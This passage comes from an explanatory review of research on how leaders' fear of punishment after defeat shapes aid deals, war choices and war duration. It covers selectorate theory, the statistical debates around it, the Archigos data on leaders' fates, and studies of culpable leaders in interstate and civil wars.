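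*A Political Economy of Aid* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2009) derives this pattern from a fuller model, in which aid benefits the leaders on both sides and harms the recipient's citizens, but not the donor's. The earlier *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2007) finds in its model that leaders who depend on a large coalition are likely to give aid if they can get valuable concessions for it. Such concessions are a public good for the donor's voters, and a leader who has to please many voters must rely on public goods.

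The 2009 article tested the argument on aid from OECD members, a group of mostly rich countries, between 1960 and 2001. Poor countries with small coalitions were the most likely to receive aid. That alone proves little, since donors who only wanted to help the poor would often choose the same countries. Countries with large coalitions were the least likely to receive aid, but those that did receive it got more, which is harder to explain by need. It would make sense if their leaders demanded more aid to make a deal.

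A government at war could use the same method on an enemy. A small-coalition leader can give up a province or change sides and still keep his job, as long as he can pay the people who keep him there. According to selectorate theory, a defeated autocrat can therefore credibly promise to follow the victor's policies if the victor leaves him enough resources to pay his supporters. A defeated democratic leader would find that promise much harder to keep, because the voters he needs would have to live with the policies.

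Even so, a government may not want to rely on an enemy leader's word. If the victor wants a change of policy rather than territory, the loser can go back to the old policy once the victor's army has gone home. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2006), in *Selection institutions and war aims*, argued that states with large coalitions are more willing than others to solve this commitment problem by fighting on until they have removed the enemy leader. They found some support for this in data on international disputes. Such a policy gives the enemy leader a strong reason to hold out, because he is not being offered a settlement that leaves him in office.

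The aid model explains only those private deals in which a leader sells a concession and stays in power. A leader who takes money and a safe house abroad does not have to compensate the supporters he leaves behind, though he may need their cooperation until he has handed over what he sold. The basic theory also does not account for a leader's fear of what will happen to him after he loses office. In the 2002 model, losing office is worth zero to every leader, whether he retires safely or is executed. That difference is central to Goemans's explanation of long wars.

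### Would supporters punish a leader for a war that is over?

Debs and Goemans objected that *V*(*z*), the value of the war's result, appears on only one side of the condition. After the war the country has either won the province or lost it, and replacing the leader will not change that. Supporters get *V*(*z*) under either leader, so if they think about the future, it should appear on both sides and cancel out. The member of the large coalition would then compare 0.2 with 0.1 and keep the leader even after a terrible defeat. If so, large-coalition leaders have no special reason to avoid losing wars.

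One way to repair the theory is to suppose that supporters treat defeat as evidence of incompetence, as the voters in Downs and Rocke's model do. A lost war then lowers *μ*, the leader's expected future competence. Coalition size still matters, because a small drop in *μ* would lose a supporter whose margin is 0.1 but not one whose margin is 9.9. But the prediction becomes narrower, because a defeat that everybody expected, or that a new leader inherited, is little evidence of his incompetence and should do him little harm.

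Jessica Weeks, a political scientist who studies dictatorships, has questioned the other half of the prediction, that small-coalition leaders can survive losing a war. She argues that the senior figures around a dictator often have their own sources of power, which they may keep when he falls. In the example, a general who is 95% sure of keeping his position can expect 9.5 from a challenger, not 0.1. He then gains only 0.5 by staying loyal, so a defeat worth −1 to him would turn him against the leader. A small coalition of strong, independent generals may therefore be quicker to punish failure than the theory implies.

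Large coalitions may also work differently from the way the theory describes. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, built simple models from the theory's core assumptions. These models did not clearly predict two of its best-known conclusions, that democracies stay at peace with each other and that leaders with large coalitions rely on public goods. Arena and Nicoletti argued that those conclusions depended on some peculiar choices in the original models, which the theory's assumptions did not justify.

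Arena and Nicoletti thought that leaders with large coalitions might instead provide more club goods, which benefit one group but not others. A farm subsidy or a tax break for pensioners can benefit millions of a party's voters and relatively few of the other side's. A leader who can keep his voters this way needs a military victory less. Arena and Nicoletti still considered the size of the winning coalition important, and proposed revising the theory rather than abandoning it.

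### Coalition size or democracy?

Critics have also challenged, on statistical grounds, the theory's claim that large coalitions produce more public goods. The measures of *W* and *S* were built from standard ratings of democracy, so measured coalition size closely tracked democracy itself. Showing that coalition size had an effect of its own required controlling for democracy.

Clarke and Stone (2008) showed in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that the original analysis had not really controlled for democracy. It had first predicted the democracy score from *W* and *S*, then used only the part that the prediction missed as the control. This attributed whatever democracy and coalition size had in common entirely to coalition size. Clarke and Stone proved that this method gives the same estimate for coalition size as leaving democracy out.

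Clarke and Stone then re-estimated the results of two central chapters of the 2003 book with the actual variables. In the original results, government spending was about 2.3 percentage points of GDP higher with the largest coalitions than with the smallest, but in the corrected results it was about 4.5 points lower. Of 70 estimated effects of coalition size, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The faulty method had exaggerated 64 of the 70. The book had estimated that the largest coalitions added almost 13.5 years to life expectancy, which Clarke and Stone calculated was more than four times the correct figure.

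Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of their method but not the critics' conclusion. In *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), they ran new tests that controlled for the elements of democracy other than coalition size. Coalition size had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. For 25 of the 31, it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did. In 2009 Ryan Kennedy published a further critique of the evidence, *Survival and Accountability*.

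The two chapters dealt mainly with taxes, spending, health and similar matters, so the correction does not directly overturn the 2004 findings about which wars leaders choose. But it weakens the reasoning behind them, because if large-coalition leaders do not rely especially on public goods, it is less clear why military victory should matter more to their supporters. Clarke and Stone also reported a correlation of 0.99 between the measures of *W* and *W*/*S*. In the theory, *W* determines the mix of rewards and *W*/*S* determines loyalty. Because the two measures were so highly correlated, the data could not show whether small-coalition leaders survive because they reward supporters well or because their supporters are afraid of being left out.

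Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since introduced a new measure of coalition size, which runs from 0 to 1. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) used it with data on 165 countries between 1970 and 2019, and added up scores for public services, corruption and freedom of assembly to get each country's "total rewards". Moving from a fairly small coalition (0.4) to a fairly large one (0.8) raised the total by about one standard deviation. The total changed much less between a leader's first and tenth year in office, falling by about 13% of a standard deviation.

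These estimates compare each country with itself over time, which controls for many lasting differences between countries. But about four fifths of the increase in total rewards comes from freedom of assembly, which many people would count as part of democracy. The effect on public services alone was about two fifths of a standard deviation. The analysis also has no separate control for democracy, so it does not settle the dispute with Clarke and Stone.

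### When democratic leaders gamble

The simple version of the theory leaves out gambling for resurrection. Valenzuela Correa and Smith built it into a selectorate model in which leaders decide whether to start an international dispute and how much to spend on winning it. A dispute makes both very good and very bad results more likely, and supporters then decide whether to keep the leader.

Suppose a leader's standing is, on average, some margin above or below the level he needs, and chance events move it with a standard deviation of 1. A dispute doubles the standard deviation without changing the average. These invented numbers, with the normal distribution that the model uses, give the following chances of survival.

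| Leader | Average margin | Stays in office without a dispute | Stays in office with a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat with a modest lead | +1 | 84% | 69% |
| Democrat who is likely to fall | −1 | 16% | 31% |
| Long-established autocrat | +5 | almost 100% | 99% |

The first leader avoids disputes unless he cares about the issue enough to risk his job. The second nearly doubles his chance of survival by starting a dispute, and would stay out only if he strongly disliked the idea of starting one. The third can largely do as he pleases. The same calculation applies to a democrat and an autocrat with equal margins, but established autocrats seldom have margins close to zero.

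An autocrat builds this margin by learning whom he trusts and replacing the rest. Suppose a leader with a coalition of 10 and a selectorate of 1,000 has a 30% chance each year of recognising any supporter he dislikes. By the model's formula, a supporter has a 70% chance of keeping his place through the leader's first year, 78% in the eleventh and 98% in the twenty-first. As their places become safer, supporters value the leader's private goods more and become more loyal. New autocrats therefore behave more like democratic leaders, while established ones start more disputes and spend less on winning them. This process makes much less difference in a large coalition, where private goods are worth little to each person.

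The model is open to the objection that Debs and Goemans made to the original theory. It assumes that the outcome of the dispute affects supporters' payoff only if they keep the leader. In the model, the gamble can help him stay in power because success abroad makes him worth keeping.

Valenzuela Correa and Smith tested the predictions about time in office with monthly data on the leaders of 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. New democratic and autocratic leaders started disputes at similar rates. The rate then rose with time in office among autocrats and fell among democrats, most clearly for disputes in which the initiating country used force. Time in office had a weaker relationship with being the target of a dispute, as expected, since leaders have less control over what other governments do.

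They did not test the prediction that leaders in danger of removal gamble, because they had no reliable measure of how likely each leader was to fall. The closest they came was to study elections, which make a leader easier to remove. In 105 democracies between 1945 and 2014, they found no robust relationship between an approaching election and involvement in disputes. The model does not clearly predict such a relationship, because an election should make doomed leaders bolder and leaders with a modest lead more careful, and these effects may cancel out across all democratic leaders.

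## What happened to leaders after they lost: the historical records

Selectorate theory predicts that democratic leaders will usually lose office after a defeat and autocrats will usually keep it, while Debs and Goemans expected nearly the reverse. To test these predictions, researchers need a list of every country's leaders that records when and how each left office and what happened to them afterward. Several lists of leaders existed by the 1990s, but they had gaps, sometimes listed two rulers for a country at once, and contained little beyond dates. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, described a fuller dataset that has since become a standard source. Archigos originally covered 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and a later version continues to 2015.

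### Whom Archigos counts, and what it counts as punishment

Archigos lists one leader per country at a time, the person who actually held power. This is normally the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential system or a hybrid like France's, and the party chairman in a communist state. It also counts Rafael Trujillo as the Dominican Republic's leader from 1938 to 1942, although he was not formally president then. Half of all leaders lasted about two years or less, but one in twenty ruled for more than 16 years.

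Leaders can leave office regularly, irregularly, through removal by a foreign state, or through natural death. Only direct action such as an invasion counts as removal by a foreign state. A coup by local forces is an irregular removal even if another government arranged it, as in the overthrow of Iran's prime minister Mohammad Mossadeq.

Archigos also records the worst thing that happened to each leader within a year of leaving office: nothing, exile, prison or death. Refuge in a foreign embassy counts as exile, and house arrest as prison. Goemans and colleagues chose a short period to measure punishment for what leaders did in office, not for what they did afterwards.

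Counting only punishments within a year of leaving office misses some famous cases. Tojo Hideki, Japan's prime minister for most of the Pacific War, resigned in July 1944. The Americans arrested him in September 1945 and he was hanged in 1948, but the one-year rule counts him as unpunished. Saddam Hussein fell in April 2003, was captured that December and was hanged in 2006, so the rule includes his imprisonment but not his execution. Archigos also groups suicide with natural death and records no fate for leaders who die in office, which leaves out Hitler. All three led their countries to disastrous defeats, so the data probably understate how dangerous such defeats are for leaders.

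Other researchers have supplemented Archigos with data on what leaders were like before they faced defeat. Ellis, Horowitz and Stam (2015) collected information on leaders' backgrounds, and Carter and Smith (2020) used both datasets to estimate each leader's willingness to use force, which Williams notes some researchers call hawkishness. Most of the studies below rely on Archigos, or the lists that went into it, for what happened to leaders after defeat.

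### Exile, prison and death

The 8% and 80% figures in *Which Way Out?* combine punishments of very different severity. Goemans had information on 473 leaders who lost office by force between 1919 and 2003. Of these, 192 (41%) went into exile, 105 (22%) went to prison and 83 (18%) were killed. Among the 1,298 who left office in a regular manner, 65 went into exile, 32 went to prison and one died violently.

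Half of the punishments after a forcible removal were therefore exile. This includes self-imposed exile, so a ruler who flew abroad with a fortune counts the same as one who fled with nothing. Prison or death followed 40% of forcible removals and 2.5% of regular ones. Leaving out exile thus narrows the gap in percentage points but raises the ratio from about 11 to about 16.

Debs and Goemans compared leaders by type of government rather than by how they left office. In their data for 1919 to 2004, 41% of non-democratic leaders suffered some punishment after losing office, compared with 7% of democratic leaders. Few dictators can expect to do as well after a failure abroad as Wim Kok did. Kok resigned as Dutch prime minister over his country's part in the failure to prevent the Srebrenica massacre in Bosnia, then took well-paid seats on the boards of several large companies.

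According to Goemans and colleagues, leaders who took office irregularly were more than three times as likely to lose it irregularly. A general who seized the presidency in a coup, for example, knows that his own officers might remove him the same way.

### The year after a war

None of these rates is specific to leaders who had lost a war. In *Leaders and International Conflict*, Chiozza and Goemans tallied leaders' fates one year after a war ended.

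| Outcome of the war | Leaders | Still in office | Left safely | Exile | Prison | Violent death | Natural death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victory | 45 | 40 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Draw | 55 | 49 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Defeat | 49 | 25 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 0 | 2 |

About half of the defeated leaders were still in office a year later. Of those who had lost office and were still alive, 19 were in exile or prison and only 3 had retired safely. The models treat safe retirement as the normal fate of a democrat who loses a limited war, so it may have been rare partly because few of the losers were democrats. The danger came early. Of 25 leaders counted in the second year after a defeat, one went into exile and none went to prison.

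A year after a draw, 89% of leaders were still in office, the same share as after a victory. No leader was punished in the first year after a draw. If the draw itself protected them, a losing leader can survive by reaching a stalemate, which is usually easier than the unlikely triumph that the phrase "gambling for resurrection" suggests. But leaders who fought to a draw may have governed stronger countries or faced weaker enemies, and so may have been safer from the start.

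Among 127 leaders who had lost an international crisis, 13 (about 10%) were punished within a year, compared with 39% after a lost war.

The formula for a losing leader's choice gives some idea of whether 39% is enough to make leaders gamble. Suppose again that office is worth 1, a safe retirement 0.4 and punishment −1. Leaving out the two natural deaths, the average defeated leader in the table ended up with about 0.15. If settling is worth that much, and fighting on ends in either victory or certain punishment, a leader should continue only with a chance of victory above 58%, which few leaders in a losing war have.

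So the average defeated leader still had a good deal to lose. Goemans made a similar point about starting wars, arguing that the danger of defeat refuted Downs and Rocke's version of gambling, which assumes that a leader in trouble will be no worse off after losing a war. His argument holds for leaders on average, but he also accepted that a gamble might be worthwhile for a leader who already expected a coup. His explanation of long wars requires that some leaders face much more danger than average after even a moderate defeat. The table cannot show which leaders these were, because it counts both the loss of a province and the fall of the capital as defeats.

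### Estimating how much defeat adds to the danger

Leaders who lose wars differ from other leaders in many ways, and some were likely to lose office anyway. Researchers try to separate the effect of defeat from these other differences with a hazard model. The hazard is the chance that a leader still in office will lose power in the next short period, such as a month. The model estimates how much each condition, such as a recession or a lost war, multiplies that chance. It can also use the time served by leaders who died in office or were still governing when the data ended.

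The results are reported as coefficients, and raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives a multiplier. Debs and Goemans estimated a coefficient of 0.843 for defeat among non-democratic leaders, a multiplier of about 2.3. A non-democratic leader with a 2% chance of losing office in a given month would have a chance of about 4.6% after a defeat.

That estimate combines every way of losing office. Goemans estimated regular and forcible removal separately. In the model of forcible removal, a leader who loses an election drops out of the comparison at that point, much as a participant who moves away drops out of a medical study.

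In Goemans's results, defeat in a war multiplied the hazard of forcible removal by about 8 in the first year and had no statistically significant effect on regular removal. He assumed that a defeat carries half its weight in the second year and one-third in the third, so the multiplier for forcible removal falls to about 2.8 and then 2. Defeat in a crisis multiplied the hazard of forcible removal by 2.4. When Goemans combined all exits in one model, the multiplier for a lost war was only 2, since most leaders leave regularly and defeat did little to hasten that.

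Goemans also calculated the chance of a forcible removal within a year for leaders who had come to power irregularly.

| Government | Stayed at peace | Started a war and lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracy | 9% | 24% |
| Mixed regime | 15% | 37% |
| Parliamentary democracy | 3% | 9% |
| Presidential democracy | 6% | 15% |

The chance rises by a factor of roughly two and a half to three in every row because the model applies the same multipliers to all governments, so the table cannot be used to tell whether defeat matters more in dictatorships than in democracies. But the same multipliers add 22 percentage points to the risk for the leader of a mixed regime and only 6 for a prime minister.

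The factor is below 8 because leaders' hazard of forcible removal was about a third of its peacetime level while they were involved in a crisis or war that they had started. Goemans suggested that the people most likely to carry out a coup may have been busy at the front. It is also possible that leaders start conflicts when they already feel safe. When Goemans analysed each kind of government separately, he found the reduction among autocrats and leaders of mixed regimes but not among democratic leaders.

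### Do democrats or dictators pay more for defeat?

The dispute predates Archigos. In *War and the Fate of Regimes*, Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller (1992) used every country's participation in international wars between 1816 and 1975 to study when wars led to violent changes of regime. As they expected, this depended on whether a country had started the war, whether it won and how heavy its losses were. But an election that replaces a prime minister who lost a war leaves the regime intact, so the study could not show how democracies usually punish failure.

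Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson followed it in 1995 with *War and the Survival of Political Leaders*, which studied how long leaders stayed in office after a war began. Defeat and heavy losses endangered leaders of every kind. Long experience in office protected autocrats more than it protected democratic leaders. Later researchers have often read these two studies as evidence that democratic leaders are more sensitive to the result of a war. That reading goes somewhat beyond the findings, since a dictator with 20 years in power may survive a defeat because his hold on office is strong enough to withstand most threats.

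Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, and Debs and Goemans (2010) reached a different conclusion. In both studies, defeat significantly raised the risk of losing office only for non-democratic leaders. However, an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't differ. When Debs and Goemans compared the two effects directly, the gap was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that a gap that large would appear by chance up to one time in ten even if defeat affected both kinds of leader equally. Their results are good evidence that defeat makes non-democratic leaders more likely to lose office, but much weaker evidence that it affects democratic leaders less.

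Hazard models also measure sensitivity as a ratio, which can make democrats look safer than they are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a democrat has a 25% chance of losing office in an ordinary year and an autocrat has a 5% chance. If defeat adds 10 percentage points for each, the democrat's risk grows by a factor of 1.4 and the autocrat's by a factor of 3, so the autocrat looks more sensitive to defeat even though the added risk is the same. An adviser telling a leader how much defeat would increase his risk would probably use percentage points.

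Chiozza and Goemans later analyzed each kind of government separately and found that defeat raised the risk of forcible removal in democracies too. They estimated that defeat multiplied the risk by about 39 in autocracies, 12 in mixed regimes, 43 in parliamentary democracies and 17 in presidential ones. These figures are large partly because forcible removals are so rare in peacetime, especially in democracies. They are also very imprecise. For parliamentary democracies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to more than 500.

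The estimates are imprecise because there are so few cases. If no leader in a category was ever removed by force, an ordinary hazard model estimates an infinitely large effect. Chiozza and Goemans had this problem with leaders who won a war while the economy was growing, none of whom were removed by force. They used a method that pulls extreme estimates towards zero, which they also needed for the democracies. This makes the estimates usable, but they are still based on few defeats.

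One of their results fits poorly with the claim that defeat affects only forcible removal. In rich countries, most of which are democracies, a lost war multiplied the hazard of *regular* removal by about 12. This increase would be expected if voters there punish defeat, though this estimate too must rest on very few wars. Together, the estimates count against the idea that autocrats as a class can lose wars safely, but they do not show that democratic leaders can.

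### Who gets the blame, and who can act on it

Some of the disagreement may come from grouping very different leaders together. *The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) separates culpable leaders from the rest. It counts leaders as culpable if they were in office when the war began, or if they took over during the war and had a political connection to a culpable predecessor. A prime minister whose country was attacked can therefore be culpable, while a domestic political opponent who takes power during the war is not.

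In slides for the National Academies, Croco listed 396 leaders of 291 warring states in 85 wars, so changes of leader during a war were fairly common. She found that domestic audiences were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost, but spared non-culpable ones. Culpable leaders were also more likely to achieve favourable outcomes. In a random sample of civil wars between 1980 and 2010, Prorok found a similar pattern among both government and rebel leaders. Those responsible for the war were more likely to be punished when it went badly.

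These findings support the repaired version of selectorate theory, in which supporters forgive a leader for a defeat in a war he inherited, but Greece's war with Turkey fits it less well. Prime Minister Eleftherios Venizelos sent the army to Anatolia in 1919 and lost an election the next year. His royalist opponents took over, brought back King Constantine and pushed deeper into Anatolia. After the army collapsed in 1922, Constantine went into exile, and a firing squad shot six of the men held responsible, including three former prime ministers. The six had expanded a war that their opponents began. If a successor escalates an inherited war, the people who decide his fate may hold him responsible for it, whatever his connection to the leader who started it.

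Blame endangers a leader only if somebody can act on it, so Croco and Weeks, in *War outcomes and leader tenure* (2016), considered both leaders' culpability and their vulnerability to removal. They found that war outcomes affected how long culpable democratic leaders stayed in office, as well as culpable dictators whose political institutions left them vulnerable. War outcomes made no difference to how long less vulnerable dictators stayed in office, whether or not they were culpable.

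This fits Weeks's earlier division of autocracies into four types. In machines and juntas, senior party officials or military officers can discipline the leader. Bosses (civilian rulers) and strongmen (military rulers) have gained personal control of appointments and the security forces, and those around them find it hard to organise against them. Saddam Hussein was a boss in this sense, which helps explain how he survived the loss of Kuwait.

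Croco and Weeks's distinction explains much of the earlier conflict between findings. Autocrats will look vulnerable after a defeat in a sample with many juntas, and secure in one with many personal dictatorships. But a ruler nobody at home can remove may still fall to a foreign army. Idi Amin survived the 1978 mutiny in Uganda, but fled abroad the following year when Tanzanian troops took his capital. Like the dictator in the earlier illustration, such a leader has good reason to settle before an invasion.

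### What the record can tell us about leaders' fears

Leaders choose many of their wars, so the defeats on record are not a random sample. If the leaders who would suffer most from defeat avoid risky wars, the record will contain few of their defeats, and those few will come from unusual circumstances. This is a particular problem when studying democracies, which tend to fight when they expect to win. Their small number of defeats may be a sign that their leaders fear losing.

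Goemans doubted that leaders' caution about which wars to fight could explain his results. If leaders were avoiding the wars that most endangered them, he reasoned, defeat should be only weakly linked to forcible removal, and he found a strong link. But leaders who already fear a coup have less to lose from a war, so they may start more of them. If so, some of those who fell after a defeat would have fallen anyway. The hazard models adjust for the type of government, economic growth and how the leader took power, but not for coup plots known only to the leader's secret police.

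When colleagues push a leader out during a failing war, the final defeat is attributed to the successor. Tojo, for example, had been out of office for a year when Japan surrendered. Counts of how defeated leaders fared can also miss some who suffered for the defeat, and include successors whose task was to end the war.

The greatest difficulty is that leaders act on the fate they expect, but the data record only what happened to them. A dictator who is terrified of a coup may purge the army, move his family abroad and fight on until he gets a draw. If this works, he appears in the data as a leader who was never in danger. Another leader may trust his generals until they arrest him, and the data then record a fate he did not expect when he was making decisions about the war.

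Even well-informed people can misjudge how a war will affect a leader's career. Chiozza and Goemans's chapter *International conflict and the fate of leaders* opens with the columnist Anna Quindlen, who wrote in March 1991, just after the victory over Iraq, that she was reasonably sure George Bush would win re-election. He lost the following year. Bülent Ecevit, the Turkish prime minister during the successful Cyprus war of 1974, also lost office in an election. Goemans found that victory in war had only weak and uncertain effects on leaders' survival. A leader who prolongs a war because he believes that winning would save him may therefore be mistaken.

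Leaders can learn from what happened to others. Goemans and colleagues found that transitions to democracy since the 1970s were more likely to fail where the previous autocrat had been punished after leaving office. Officers who see their former president in prison may decide they are safer in power. Alternatively, the new governments that punished their predecessors may already have had the most dangerous enemies, which would produce the same pattern.

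## Do endangered leaders fight longer: statistical tests on wars between states and civil wars

The prospect of punishment could make a leader fight on, but it could also make him settle before a moderate defeat becomes a disastrous one. To find out which happens more often, researchers have compared the length and outcome of many wars. They cannot observe a leader's estimate of his chances of exile or execution, so some use the type of government as a proxy, on the theory that it largely determines what happens to a defeated leader. Others use the leader's responsibility for the war, which may make supporters less forgiving. The two groups have reached quite different conclusions.

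### Mixed regimes in wars between states

Goemans found that wars lasted longer and killed more soldiers on both sides when the losing side was a mixed regime. In *War and Punishment*, he described mixed regimes as governments in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no access to it. The death toll matters because a war can also last long if two governments barely fight but refuse to make peace.

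This measure is only a rough guide to the danger a leader faces, because it rates every leader of a mixed regime as equally endangered, though one may have loyal generals and another may expect a coup. Mixed regimes may also differ from other governments in their armies, allies or enemies, and any of these differences could make their wars longer.

In *Logics of War*, Weisiger (2013) tested the claim again on 103 wars between states since the defeat of Napoleon, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He scored the losing side's government on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for the most autocratic governments to 10 for the most democratic. If Goemans is right, wars should last longest when the loser scores in the middle of the scale, so Weisiger included the square of the score to allow estimated war length to rise and then fall as the score increases.

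The estimates for duration bent in the direction Goemans predicted but were not statistically significant. Wars with partly democratic losers had almost the same predicted length as wars with fully autocratic ones. Battle deaths were lower the more democratic the loser was, across the whole scale, so they did not peak in the middle either.

The new test weakens Goemans's finding but does not refute it. Weisiger had complete information for only 77 wars, and half of the losing sides had Polity scores of −5 or lower, so there were few partly democratic losers to study. A squared term also produces a smooth curve, so it would understate the effect if only a narrow band of governments gambled. A middling Polity score also does not exactly match Goemans's definition of a mixed regime.

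### How long leaders can fight for their own sake

Weisiger had a theoretical reason to doubt that leaders' private motives could produce very destructive wars. A leader who fights for his own sake has to persuade soldiers, generals and taxpayers that the war serves the country. He can do this for a while because he sees battlefield reports and details of the negotiations that they do not. But each lost battle makes his account harder to believe, and eventually the people around him force him to settle or replace him with someone who will. This happens sooner when the fighting is harder, so a war that serves only the leader can be long or intense but not both.

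Weisiger drew several predictions from this argument. Diversionary wars should be short, because a leader who wants to distract the public has to fight where the public can see the results. His main example is the Falklands War of 1982. A leader pursuing a policy that the public would not support can keep a war going longer, but only if most people pay it little attention, as they may with a guerrilla war in a distant country. Both kinds of war should end sooner if the fighting is intense, or if the loser or the side that started the war is a democracy, since democracies have more ways to restrain a leader.

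The prediction about democratic losers had the strongest support. By Weisiger's main estimate, a war with a fully democratic loser was about 2.4 times as likely to end at any given time as a war with a fully autocratic one. Democratic losers still settled sooner when Weisiger separated settlements from conquests, so the result does not only reflect Germany's rapid conquest of several democracies in the Second World War. Wars that democracies started also tended to be less destructive, but that result was usually not statistically significant.

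The evidence on intensity is weaker. Across all wars, harder fighting did not significantly speed up settlement. Weisiger argued that wars caused by commitment problems were hiding the effect, and he found that intense wars did settle sooner if the balance of power had changed little beforehand. However, the estimates were significant only at the 10% level. The result also does not show that people at home were restraining their leaders, because the private information explanation makes the same prediction, since two governments that disagree about who is stronger will find out faster if they fight harder.

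Weisiger acknowledged that he could not directly measure which wars leaders fought for private reasons. His argument also best fits leaders who start a war for such reasons, while Goemans wrote about leaders who are already losing one, whatever its cause. A losing leader may not need to deceive his supporters if they also fear the peace, as Goemans and Fey believed the German elite did in 1916.

### Shifts in power and the deadliest wars

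About a tenth of the wars in Weisiger's data were both intense and more than a year long, and they caused 86% of all battle deaths. He attributed wars of this kind to commitment problems. In his account, a government that expects to grow weaker fights until it has prevented the decline or can no longer fight. The country it attacks may not understand this fear and may conclude that the attacker is aggressive by nature. If so, it will refuse any terms short of unconditional surrender.

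Weisiger could not measure fear of decline directly, so he used the change in the two sides' relative strength over the ten years before the war. He calculated strength from population, heavy industry, energy use, and the size and cost of the armed forces. If country A starts the decade twice as strong as country B and ends it equally strong, the score is 0.5. The table compares his predictions for wars that followed a small shift in power (the 10th percentile) and wars that followed a large one (the 90th).

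| | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
| Wars lasting more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Wars killing more than 100,000 soldiers | Well under 1% | About 10% |
| Chance that the war ends in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |

The difference is even larger for settlements alone. Wars that followed a small shift typically reached a settlement in about three months, while fewer than a quarter of those that followed a large shift settled within two years.

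These results are strong, but the measure behind them is imperfect. It misses Britain's fear of decline before the Crimean War, because Britain feared that Russia might capture Constantinople, which had not yet happened and so had not changed anyone's strength. It gives a high score to Vietnam's war with Cambodia, although Weisiger knew of no clear evidence that either side feared decline. The link between power shifts and destructive wars was statistically significant in every version he tried with his standard controls, but not when he left out control variables.

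Large shifts in power may also be related to the danger leaders face at home. Some come from domestic upheaval, such as the 1979 revolution that weakened Iran before Iraq attacked it. A new revolutionary government may have good reason to distrust its neighbours, but its leaders may also have more to fear from defeat than those of a settled government. Weisiger controlled for how democratic the loser was but not for how secure its leader was, so his models cannot fully separate the two explanations.

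### Leaders who started the war and leaders who inherited it

Measures based on the type of government treat all of a country's leaders alike, although a prime minister who began a war may face very different risks from an opponent who replaced him halfway through. Croco (2015), in *Peace at What Price?*, argued that leaders who are culpable for a war therefore fight it very differently from others. A culpable leader who settles for less than victory effectively admits that going to war was a mistake. A successor from outside his circle can blame him for the war and get out of it. Dwight Eisenhower attacked Harry Truman's Korea policy during the 1952 election campaign, and Weisiger noted that the change of president arguably brought the end of that war closer.

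Croco's finding that culpable leaders achieve better outcomes fits this argument, but it has other possible explanations. A leader who chooses when to attack can pick a war he expects to win, while a successor often takes over a war already going badly. Culpable leaders would then do better even if none of them feared punishment. Better outcomes also don't prove that culpable leaders fight longer, since a quick victory is a good outcome too.

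Prorok (2013), in *Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War*, tested the effect on duration directly. Her random sample covers 60 civil conflicts that were under way between 1980 and 2010, divided into 102 pairs of a government and a rebel group, with 479 leaders. She decided who was culpable in much the same way as Croco. A leader who took over later would count as culpable if he had, for example, been a government minister at the start of the war or co-founded the rebel group. The exception was the successors of one-man rulers, whom Prorok did not count as culpable because she reasoned that people would blame the ruler alone.

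The table gives her estimates of the chance that a war ended in a given year. The last column shows how many wars would still be going after five years if that chance stayed the same.

| Leaders in power | Chance that the war ends in a year | Wars still going after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither culpable | 14.3% | 46% |
| One culpable | 7.3% | 68% |
| Both culpable | 4.8% | 78% |

The top row rests on little evidence, because only 49 of the 1,038 conflict years in the data had no culpable leader on either side. The difference between one culpable leader and two was significant only at the 10% level.

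Prorok also studied how the wars ended, judging each side's result against its own aims. In 1979, for example, Mauritania gave up its claim to Western Sahara in an agreement with the rebel movement Polisario. Most datasets would record a negotiated settlement for both sides, but Prorok recorded a major victory for Polisario and a partial loss for Mauritania. She called a result extreme if a side achieved all its aims or suffered a total military defeat. She estimated that a culpable leader had a 68% chance of an extreme result, compared with 19% for a leader who was not culpable. Culpable leaders also had a lower estimated chance of making concessions on the main issues, at 15% compared with 61%.

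One would expect leaders who gamble to have fewer compromises, more triumphs and more disasters, but one of Prorok's other results fits less well. Being culpable raised a leader's chance of a favourable outcome by just under 40 percentage points on the stronger side in a war and by about 20 points when the sides were evenly matched, but had no clear effect on the weaker side. Gambling for resurrection is supposed to be a losing leader's strategy, and a leader who holds out from a position of strength may just be bargaining hard.

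Another result counts against Weisiger's argument that heavy fighting forces leaders to compromise. As casualties rose from the 25th percentile to the 75th, the estimated chance that a leader would make concessions fell from 68% to 52%. Prorok had expected this, reasoning that a leader whose side has suffered heavily needs a better outcome to justify the losses.

Prorok found that culpable leaders were punished more often after doing badly, so they had reason to fear punishment. This does not prove that the fear made them fight on.

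### Coups during civil wars

Officers can remove a leader during a war, and they often try. Bell and Sudduth (2017) found that coup attempts were about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. A coup could cut short a leader's gamble if the plotters want peace, but the risk of a coup could keep even a willing leader from settling if the plotters object to the peace terms.

*Who Punishes the Leader* examined both possibilities with data on 311 leaders who governed during civil wars in 79 countries between 1989 and 2015. These leaders faced 42 coup attempts, 22 led by members of the ruling coalition and 20 by outsiders, typically junior or middle-ranking officers. The paper measured how badly the war was going by the number of government soldiers killed over the previous year.

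Junior officers and their men suffer most of the deaths, so they have good reason to remove a leader who refuses to end a losing war. In wars for which the leader was culpable, the estimated chance of a coup attempt by outsiders was 0.67% a year when government deaths were at the 25th percentile and 1.03% when they were at the 75th. Attempts by insiders did not become significantly more likely as deaths rose.

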